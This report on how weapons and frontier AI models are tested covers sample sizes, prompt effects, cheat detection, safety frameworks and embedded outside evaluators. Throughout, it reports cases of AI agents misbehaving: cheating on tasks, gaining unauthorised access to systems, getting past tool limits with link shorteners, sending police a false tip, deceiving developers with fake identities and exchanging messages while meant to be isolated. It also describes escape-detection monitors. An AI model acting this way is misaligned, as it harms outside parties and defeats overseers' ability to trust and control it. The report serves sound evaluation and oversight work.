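This reason has some force. A single report may reveal little, but a program that reads 25 years of them could assemble a list of weaknesses that American forces have never fixed. But officials had already cleared these versions for the public. Copies also exist elsewhere, so a foreign intelligence service has probably lost very little. The watchdog group POGO, which has preserved copies, argues that the removal conflicts with two laws. One requires an annual report with no restrictions on its distribution,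 and the other requires the Pentagon to post reports to Congress on a public website.

On 12 August Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked Hegseth to reverse the staff cuts and restore the reports. They called the public reports one of the office's most important functions, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). In their letter, they set a deadline of 26 August for answers to 26 questions, including what analysis the estimated savings were based on and what role the smaller staff had played in shortening the oversight list.

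Public reports also let outsiders check the testers' work. In its summary for 2023, DOT&E wrote that it had found 52% of systems suitable over the previous seven years, and gave the count as 61 of 131. But 61 of 131 is 47%, and readers could spot the mistake because the office had published the count as well as the percentage.

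## Choosing test conditions and sample sizes for frontier models

Evaluators of frontier models choose the tasks, the prompt wording, the scaffold, the tools, the number of attempts and the effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Each is a factor, like altitude or weather in a missile test.

The right levels depend on the claim. To find out whether a model could break into a company's network, evaluators should give it good tools and a high effort setting, because a serious attacker would. A safety evaluation, as Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines it, instead measures how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm, so evaluators also need to test the model with the settings and safeguards that ordinary users have.

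### What current tests vary

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated corporate network. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the model broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The evaluators had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. This result gives 95% confidence that the model's success rate is at least 78%, but only under those conditions.

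Testing with and without safeguards, and with and without defenders, would make four combinations, and AISI ran one of them. The quickest attempt cost an estimated $50 in computing. At that price, 12 runs of each of the other three combinations would cost $1,800, and the runs with defenders would also take the defenders' time.

Some evaluators do test every combination. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three prompts. The study had 1,518 runs, which equals 22 × 23 × 3, so each combination was run once.

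For each of 20 models, the security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that testers run each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Faisal doesn't give the scaffold, the effort setting or the number of variants per scenario, all of which a buyer would need to judge whether the rates apply to their own setup.

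Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, much as the Pentagon withholds its independent test dataset. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but outsiders have a harder time seeing which conditions the tests cover.

### How much the prompt matters

Recent experiments suggest that evaluators should vary their prompts, though many use only one. Kouremetis compared a plain prompt with one that told the model to solve the task legitimately, and with a longer version that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line telling two Anthropic models that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to play chess in a test of its "ability", then added a definition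 of the model's "own ability" that implied it should rely on its own thinking.

| Experiment | Cheating with the original prompt | Cheating with the added text |
|---|---|---|
| Kouremetis, 22 models, strictest prompt | 33.0% | 8.5% |
| peralice, Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| peralice, Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Hoang, GPT-6 Astra | 20 of 20 runs | 0 of 5 runs |

The two Fable models show an interaction between model and prompt. Fable 5.2 cheated 23 points less than its predecessor without the extra line and 46 points less with it, so the size of the improvement depends on whether the user includes that line. Kouremetis found that prompts against cheating increased it in four models. With only 23 runs per model and prompt, some of those increases may be chance, but the average fall in cheating across all 22 models is far too large to be chance.

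Hoang's five runs are enough to show that the definition mattered, but not that it solved the problem, because a model that used a chess engine in 45% of runs would still have a 5% chance of avoiding it in all five. Hoang also questions whether using the engine was cheating under the original prompt, since a model trained to use tools might reasonably treat them as part of its ability.

### Counting the cheats

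AISI counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or the rules explicitly prohibit it. A language model checks the record of each run for violations. AISI calls the resulting rates lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases.

False alarms matter more when cheating is rare. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It would flag 1.6% of runs from a model that cheats 0.8% of the time, and 4.2% of runs from a model that cheats 4.1% of the time. The second model cheats about five times as often as the first but would be flagged less than three times as often.

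*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting known loopholes in coding tasks, so that software can detect when an agent uses one. However, this check covers only the planted loopholes.

Cheating also distorts measures of ability. In Kouremetis's baseline runs, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Passes obtained by cheating therefore made up 15.4% of all runs, or 37% of the passes. Kouremetis contrasts the 37% with an earlier count by the US standards agency NIST, which found cheating in 0.3% of its logs from the same benchmark. NIST's figure is a share of all runs, so it is fairer to compare it with the 15.4%, which is still about 50 times as high. Different models, prompts and detection methods could all have contributed to the gap. CAISI, NIST's centre for AI standards, also used a language model to search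 its logs, and found agents that had obtained solutions or exploited the grader.

### A test plan for a coding agent

Suppose a software company wants to know whether an agent can fix bugs and add features in its code. It could start with five factors at two levels each.

| Factor | First level | Second level |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Python | Rust |
| Repository size | 10,000 lines | 1 million lines |
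| Length of work (for a skilled engineer) | 30 minutes | One day |
| Tool access | Editor and test runner | Also a terminal and package downloads |
| Effort setting | Medium | Maximum |

The testers record whether the code passes hidden tests and whether the agent cheated. They also time how long an engineer needs to make the code acceptable, which gives them a continuous measure.

Testers hold the model version, scaffold, standing instructions and safeguards at the values the company will use. They write several versions of each request and distribute them evenly across the conditions, so that the results don't depend on one wording. They run the trials in random order because the developer might update the model halfway through. If the company will accept the agent's first answer, the testers count only first attempts. An agent that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts will succeed at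 least once in five attempts 83% of the time, but this helps the company only if someone can tell which answer is right.

Language, repository size and length of work are properties of the task, and their combinations give eight kinds of task. With ten of each kind, the testers need 80 tasks. They can run each task under all four combinations of tools and effort, which takes 320 runs and covers all 32 conditions.

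A half fraction would need only 160 runs, but it could mislead the testers. Suppose the agent cheats in 17% of runs when the work is long, the tools are broad and the effort is at maximum, and in 1% of runs otherwise. The standard half fraction includes this combination only for large Rust repositories and small Python ones. Those two pairings make up half of its conditions and have an average cheating rate of 5%, compared with 1% for the other half. The testers might conclude that cheating depends on how language and size are paired, when neither affects it. They would also never try the dangerous combination on a large Python repository, where the agent would cheat just as often.

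The full design would include 40 runs with the dangerous combination. The agent would cheat in about 7 of them, compared with about 3 of the other 280 runs. The full design uses twice as much computing as the half fraction but needs no extra tasks. Missile testers save a missile with each run they leave out. For a coding agent, the expensive part may be writing 80 good tasks with reliable hidden tests, and testers can reuse each task under every setting.

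Reusing tasks makes some comparisons much more precise than others. Suppose the agent succeeds in 60% of runs, and runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.5 because some tasks are harder than others. The margin of error on the difference between medium and maximum effort is about 8 percentage points, because each task is run at both effort levels. The margin on the difference between Python and Rust is about 17 points, even though both comparisons use all 320 runs. Each language is tested on different tasks, so the testers need more tasks to narrow that margin.

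### Why repeated runs are not independent trials

Running a model again on the same task mostly shows how consistently it handles that task. AISI's 12 runs are 12 trials of whether GPT-6.2 Astra can break into Zero Energy, but they are a sample of only one network for a claim about corporate networks in general.

Small differences between models can be reported as rankings even when they are within the margin of error. *最新安全评估报告* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, reported how often five models attempted to cheat in AISI's cyber tests, and its headline said that GPT-5.4 ranked first. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.5 in 54 (11.4%), and Claude Mythos Preview, the lowest, in 7.8%. Even with independent runs, the margin of error on the 2.7-point gap between the two GPT models would be about 4 points. If the runs came in groups of five per task with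 a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be 3, and even the 6.3-point gap between the highest and lowest models would be within the margin of error unless the analysts compared the models task by task.

The standard statistical remedy is to treat the task as the unit of analysis. Analysts average the runs for each task, then calculate the margin of error from how much those averages vary across tasks. They should also report the number of tasks next to the number of runs.

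Runs can also influence one another directly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, some of which could see their teammates' work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. If results within such a network had a correlation of 0.2, all 256 agents would provide about as much information as five independent ones. Evaluators may not know that their runs are connected. Faisal reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages during a cybersecurity test.

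### Telling a rate of 0.8% from 4.1%

GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's list, at 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 are tied at 4.1%. Suppose these are the true rates, and testers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The formula for comparing two pass-or-fail rates gives

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.0245 × 0.9755) + 0.84 × √(0.008 × 0.992 + 0.041 × 0.959)]² / 0.033² ≈ 343

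independent runs per model. Only about 3 of Astra's 343 runs would contain a cheat, and the formula is rough with such small counts. A more cautious version gives about 400.

The runs are probably not independent. Suppose each scenario has four variants, each run five times, and the 20 runs of a scenario have a correlation of 0.2 with each other. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the testers need about 1,650 runs per model. At 20 runs per scenario, that takes about 83 scenarios, and Gray Swan has 25. More runs of the same 25 would not be enough, because at this correlation they can never provide more information than 25 / 0.2 = 125 independent runs.

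The correlation of 0.2 is assumed but plausible. A model that cheats in 20% of runs in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others has an average cheating rate of 0.8%, the same as Astra's, and a correlation of about 0.19. Such a model would be safe for most users but a poor choice for anyone whose work resembles that scenario. In peralice's benchmark, two environments accounted for most of Fable 5.2's cheating.

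Gray Swan's published margins are also wide. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, roughly what 140 independent runs would produce. An interval that wide makes the order of models with similar scores uncertain, but it doesn't explain the gap between Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is at 62.8%.

Testing both models on the same scenarios reduces the number of runs needed. A scenario that leads one model to cheat often leads the other to cheat too, and comparing the models scenario by scenario cancels out this shared effect. If the two models' cheating rates have a correlation of 0.5 across scenarios, the number of runs needed per model falls from about 1,650 to about 1,140, or 57 scenarios. With a correlation of 0.9, it falls to about 730. Gray Swan runs every model through the same set of scenarios, so analysts can make this comparison.

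Comparing the models only on these 25 scenarios takes far fewer runs, about 270 per model or 11 per scenario, because the choice of scenarios is no longer a source of random error. That comparison wouldn't show which model cheats less in other scenarios. On peralice's benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although Gray Swan found them tied. peralice calls the results very tentative, but a different set of scenarios could easily produce a gap like this.

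### Harms too rare to see in a test

If a model completes 500 independent runs without a harmful action, testers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.6%. If the runs have the same design effect of 4.8, the limit rises to about 2.8%. For a model that handles a million tasks a day, even a 0.6% rate would mean 6,000 harmful actions a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about 3 million independent runs without a harmful action.

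Developers can search records on this scale, but the rate they find depends on which records they count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three of them among roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which Claude might have had internet access, a rate of about one in 47,000. After the fourth, it searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious, which makes the rate about one in 120 million.

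Neither is a good estimate of the risk in ordinary use. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which had wrongly connected Claude to the open internet while telling it that it was in an offline simulation. The company's first search had also missed a set of relevant transcripts, so finding no incidents in such a search does not prove that there were none.

Testers can sometimes estimate the rate of a rare failure from more common events, for example by dividing the failure into steps. Suppose an agent escapes its test environment in 1 run in 100, probes an outside computer in 1 in 20 of those cases, and breaks into it in 1 in 10 of those. The whole sequence then occurs once in 20,000 runs. Testers could run the first step 2,000 times, then start 400 runs from the point where an agent has already escaped and 200 from the point where it has begun probing. They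 would expect each step to occur about 20 times. These 2,600 runs would give an estimate of the overall rate with a standard error of about 38% of that rate. Running the whole sequence from the start would take about 140,000 runs to reach the same precision.

The saving depends on the later starting points being realistic. An agent that testers place beyond a security barrier may behave differently from one that got past the barrier itself. The estimate also leaves out any route to the same harm that skips these steps.

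Another method uses the differences between prompts. For a short harmful answer, a developer can calculate how likely the model is to give it in response to each prompt, even if the answer never appears in a test. Suppose that, among 1,000 prompts, 100 have a probability above 0.001%, ten above 0.01% and one above 0.1%. If the pattern continues, one prompt in 10,000 would exceed 1% and one in 100,000 would exceed 10%. But this is an extrapolation, like predicting a missile's performance at 30,000 feet from trials below 15,000. Testing more prompts would show whether the pattern holds over part of the untested range.

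Testers can also create situations where failures are common, then multiply the failure rate by how often those situations occur in real use. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of peralice's runs in an environment designed to tempt it. If one real task in 1,000 offered a similar temptation, the model would cheat about once in 2,900 tasks. The one-in-1,000 figure has to come from records of real use.

### Realism and safety

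Missiles are tested on ranges, where a stray missile should hit nothing important, but an agent tested on the live internet can affect real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

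Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. Choosing pages at random is a good way to sample the real web, including pages that testers would never think of, but it also brought a police form into the test.

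Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders but makes the evaluations less realistic. Users will still send agents to real websites, which change without warning, contain errors and are run and used by people.

A halfway measure would let agents read live pages but not submit anything. Testers would have to check that this restriction holds, because Anthropic also found Claude using link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stronger barrier, a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task prevents harm, but testers then see only the first step of a possible attack. To see the later steps,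 they need another environment where the agent can safely continue.

In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), language models simulated the whole environment, so the agent never touched a real system. The evaluators could switch off the classifiers that normally block attacks and watch what the model attempted. GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attack activities more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. In some of those activities, it used fake identities to deceive developers.

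All the models faced simulated scenarios, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the rates themselves. An invented website may respond more helpfully than a real one would, or contain a mistake that reveals it is fake. Gilmore required Pentagon testers to validate simulations with live data, and the accidents provide a little of that data for frontier models. Evaluators could rebuild the four break-ins and the police form in simulation, run the same models many times, and check whether they take the same actions. If they never did, the simulation would be a poor substitute for the live tests that Anthropic has suspended.

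## Pass criteria, retesting and outside evaluators for frontier models

AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they use evaluation results to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

The capability thresholds in these frameworks work in the opposite direction from a military requirement. A missile passes if it meets its threshold. A model that reaches a capability threshold could do serious harm and needs stronger safeguards, so the dangerous mistake is to conclude that it is below the threshold when it isn't.

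### What the thresholds measure

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The entry on DeepMind's approval process comes from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | July 2026 | April 2025 | April 2026 |
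| Thresholds | Two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by misaligned AI, one for automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels for weapons, cyber and self-improvement capabilities | "Critical" capability levels, plus "tracked" levels in some areas |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
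| What follows | Planned safeguards and public reports | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical | The body must approve a written safety case before broad release |

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has the clearest numbers. The company considers it met if either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or the company observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase.

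The policy gives an example of doubling the rate of progress. If developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years of progress in one would give 9² = 81, and progress at *r* times the normal rate would give 9^*r*.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that METR read the unredacted report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would be a gain of about 76 against a threshold of 81. Even if the standard error of the 1.97 were only 0.1, the 95% interval would run from about 1.8 to 2.2, which includes the threshold of two. The policy states no confidence level, so it doesn't settle how to treat such a result.

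OpenAI sets a much higher threshold for a similar danger. Its Critical level for self-improvement includes a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A laboratory whose rate of progress had doubled could cross Anthropic's threshold and still be far from OpenAI's.

Most of the other criteria require judgement. Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make certain weapons, and whether a developer has a "strong argument" that its safeguards are adequate. These criteria specify one condition, the user. For novel weapons, the user is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. But the policy doesn't list the tools, prompts or number of attempts that evaluators should give this team. Anthropic says it can't yet specify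 in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The other two frameworks leave similar gaps. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that OpenAI's sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance. DeepMind makes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" (Google DeepMind, 2025), but *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

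### Who has to prove what

When results are uncertain, the verdict depends on what the company assumes beforehand. Suppose a model fails all 20 attempts to break into a well-defended network. Evaluators can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 14%. A company that presumes the model is safe would find no evidence that it had crossed a cyber threshold, while one that presumes danger would want many more attempts, because 20 failures don't rule out a 10% success rate, and an attacker who succeeds that often is still a serious threat.

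In August 2026, OpenAI assessed Astra, then an upcoming model, and put the burden of proof on the system, as the Pentagon usually does with weapons. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that evaluations and expert assessments led the company to conclude that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities. This approach will sometimes impose safeguards on a harmless model, but that usually does less harm than leaving a dangerous model without them.

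### Three judgements about Claude Mythos 5.2

The Pentagon judges separately whether a system meets its requirement, whether it is fit for use, and whether to field it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is an example of how an AI company handles these judgements.

In its system card for Mythos 5.2, a report on the model's capabilities and safety dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic concluded that the model had not met the automated-research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold. It based this claim on its general pace and the models it expected to build, not on what its current models had shown. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about one model and the second is about the company's research as a whole.

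| Judgement | Major weapon programme | Claude Mythos 5.2, under Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Has it met the threshold? | Service test agency | Anthropic's own experts |
| Is it fit for use? | Service test agency and the director of the Pentagon testing office | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Should people get it? | Acquisition officials | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |

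Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who appoint some of the directors, normally learn of the two executives' decision on a risk report afterwards. But the board and the Trust must both approve in advance if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks.

Outsiders did examine the first two judgements for earlier models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

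Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to log all critical AI development work, search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and seek outside review of its risk reports. In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause if safeguards weren't ready, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It now argues that the world may become less safe if one developer pauses while less careful rivals continue. It still promises to delay as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it.

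The argument is plausible, but it makes the consequence of crossing a threshold depend on Anthropic's view of its rivals, which outsiders will find harder to check than a test result. The company can also stop without crossing a threshold. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

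### What triggers a new evaluation

After release, a developer may change a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), standing instructions, scaffold, tools or safeguards. Customers add their own instructions and tools, and new kinds of users start using it. Small changes can matter as much as a new model. In peralice's experiment, adding one line to the prompt reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating by more than the upgrade from Fable 5.1 had.

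Anthropic's triggers mostly concern new models. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, not with every release. Between reports, it must analyse a newly released model if it judges the model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also analyse an internal model within 30 days if it finds that the model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research.

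Comparing each new version with models already analysed is sensible. If each of ten updates makes a model 5% more capable, the total gain is 63%, although no single update looks important. A developer that compared each version only with the one before might never retest. But the rule doesn't define "significantly" or clearly cover a new tool or a new group of users.

OpenAI's triggers are broader. They include significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as major new features or permission to fine-tune it (train it further), if these changes mean the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI still decides which changes are significant. Military programme managers make similar choices, but the Pentagon's AI manual tells them to set the triggers in advance.

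Outside review can also arrive late. METR published its review on 5 November, 113 days after the July date it covered. Four days later, Anthropic issued the system card for Mythos 5.2.

### How an expiring certificate would work

A certificate could state the tested configuration and conditions, and lapse on a fixed date or when the configuration changes. The date matters because users' work can change while the software stays the same. Suppose that each month, 3% of the company's work that the test still covers is replaced by kinds of task it didn't cover. About 9% of the work would be untested after three months, and about 17% after six. A company willing to accept up to 10% untested work would need a new certificate every three months.

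Suppose testers certify a coding agent on 1 March, with an expiry date of 1 June. They have given it 80 independent tasks that the developer has never seen. It solved 48 and cheated on none, so they can say with 95% confidence that it cheats in fewer than 3.7% of such tasks. The certificate names the model version, instructions, scaffold, tools and safeguards. It also sets two conditions for approving an update:

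- The testers can rule out a fall of more than 5 percentage points in the success rate.
- They have 95% confidence that the cheating rate is below 5%.

In May the developer replaces the weights, which suspends the certificate for the new version. The testers run the new version on the same tasks. Both versions solve 44 tasks, only the old one solves another 4, only the new one solves another 8, and neither solves the remaining 24. The success rate has risen from 60% to 65%, and the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 3 points to a gain of about 13. The new version therefore meets the first condition.

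But it cheats on two tasks. The testers can now say only that its cheating rate is below 7.7%, so it fails the second condition. The difference between two cheats and none could easily be due to chance, but the certificate requires evidence that the rate is low, not a lack of evidence that it has risen.

Both cheats happened when the agent could download software packages, so the developer asks for a certificate that excludes downloads. The testers need to run fresh tasks without downloads, because deleting the two bad results would mean choosing the condition to fit the data. If the agent completes 59 of these tasks without cheating, they can certify that narrower use at the 5% limit.

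Meanwhile, the customer can keep using the old version until 1 June if the developer still offers it. Unless developers promise to keep certified versions available, customers might have to choose between an uncertified agent and none.

Frequent renewals would use up test material, because developers gradually learn which kinds of task cause failures. Testers would have to replace some tasks each time and run both versions on the replacements to keep the comparison fair. This extra work is easier to justify for an agent that controls a company's servers than for one that drafts its newsletters.

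### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic brought six METR staff into its offices in October 2026 and gave them company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports, and Boero's headline, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), calls the evaluators independent.

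Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two main reasons for keeping some information private. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. METR's role is to examine this material and publish evidence and conclusions that the public can't produce for itself.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up other AI developers.

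This is a serious reason, especially for a report about how to make AI research faster, but it means readers must largely take METR's word for the conclusions. METR made this easier to judge by listing the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Forecasts for future models were among those it couldn't discuss, and Anthropic had based its November decision about the threshold on what it expected from such models.

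### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. In November, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

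Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them. They will look at training, evaluations and OpenAI's internal use of the models. Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and cheating.

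NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise but welcomes the choice of assessors and considers their investigations valuable. A narrow scope can help, because six people with a clear question may learn more in four months than they would by looking around a large company without one. The danger is that a problem lies outside every assessor's scope.

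Apollo Research makes a strong argument for early access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that outsiders who tested only finished models could not have caught the July attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A military operational test of the finished system would have missed it for the same reason. Weapons programs guard against comparable problems by involving testers during development.

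### Powers compared with the Pentagon testing office

| | Pentagon testing office | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | President, with the Senate's consent | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Access | Approves plans for most major tests and analyses the raw data | Similar to an employee's | Agreed scope and, for Apollo and Transluce, a fixed period |
| Publication | Reports to the Secretary and Congress, and the Secretary can't edit the reports | METR publishes, with redactions | Assessors publish, with redactions and possible delays |
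| Power to stop a release | No veto, but full production normally has to wait for its report | None | None |

The most important difference, in the last row, is that Anthropic and OpenAI can release a model before their embedded evaluators have reported anything. If a rule made them wait for a report, as the Pentagon usually must, each company would still decide whether to release its model, but only after receiving the outside findings.

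An evaluator's independence also depends on who appoints it. Anthropic's rules for reviewing risk reports exclude organisations with a financial interest in the company and require the trustees to approve the choice of reviewer. But the company proposes the reviewers, and it must complete such a review only in limited cases, such as when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold. The testing office has a stronger legal position, but Hegseth's 2025 order showed that a Secretary can still cut its staff.

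Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators may see. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture doesn't depend on Anthropic for its survival, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has some interest in reaching reassuring conclusions.

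### Legal duties to evaluate

OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

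The EU's law goes further by requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The code of practice also calls for independent outside evaluation in many cases, but signing it is voluntary. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

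Neither the California law nor the EU law sets a pass mark like the one for body armour. But the EU law allows the European Commission to demand that a company restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, a power the Pentagon testing office has never had over a weapon.

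## Assumptions of operational testing that frontier models break

Even independent evaluators with full access can reach the wrong conclusion if the system they test differs in important ways from the one people use. In June 2026 the Department of War announced Agent Network, a group of AI agents that will scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines how much confidence current test methods can justify in agents used to direct forces.

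### Eight assumptions behind military tests

The researchers screened 26 documents, mainly from US, British and NATO organisations, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice only if they could tell what testers examine, at which stage and against what criterion. They then identified the assumptions each practice relies on about the system under test, keeping only those that the description stated or directly implied. This produced eight assumptions in four groups.

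| Group | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| Testers can specify the system | They can divide its behaviour into classes and sample from them. They know what inputs it will receive. They know which tools and databases it will connect to. |
| The system stays stable | Repeated trials are independent samples of one process. Old results stay valid until someone declares a change. The system's objective stays fixed. |
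| Testers can judge the system from its parts | A component's behaviour on its own is a reliable guide to its behaviour inside the whole system. |
| People can supervise the system | An operator understands it and has the authority and time to intervene. |

Richard and colleagues argue that agents weaken all eight assumptions. The test results may be accurate but no longer support a claim about the system in use. For example, an agent that succeeded in 95 of 100 trials may since have gained new tools and a month of memories, so it may no longer succeed at that rate.

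The researchers inferred these weaknesses from published methods and the general properties of agents, but did not test any agents. Much of the literature predates such agents, and the Pentagon's manual for testing AI excludes generative models. Unpublished military methods may already fill some of the gaps. The paper is therefore useful for identifying where a test might mislead, but not for estimating how often that happens.

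### How the assumptions fail in practice

One of the paper's hypothetical agents tracks military units and proposes new assignments. It might propose moving a maintenance unit between support areas or, an hour before the main attacking force goes into action, taking away the unit that protects it. Testers who sort behaviour by type of action would class both proposals as "reassign a unit" and might test only the harmless one. They could add the unit's current role as a factor, but the agent can combine units, orders and timings in more ways than anyone can list.

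Another agent maintains a picture of nearby ships for a naval task group and passes it from one watch to the next. It stores its own inferences alongside the sensor reports without marking which is which. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of storing a false inference during each watch, and nobody corrects these errors. Testers who start every trial with an empty memory and run the agent for one watch will find an error in about 1% of trials. After 30 watches at sea, the chance that the memory contains at least one false inference is 1 − 0.99^30, or 26%. The software version has not changed, so nothing triggers a retest.

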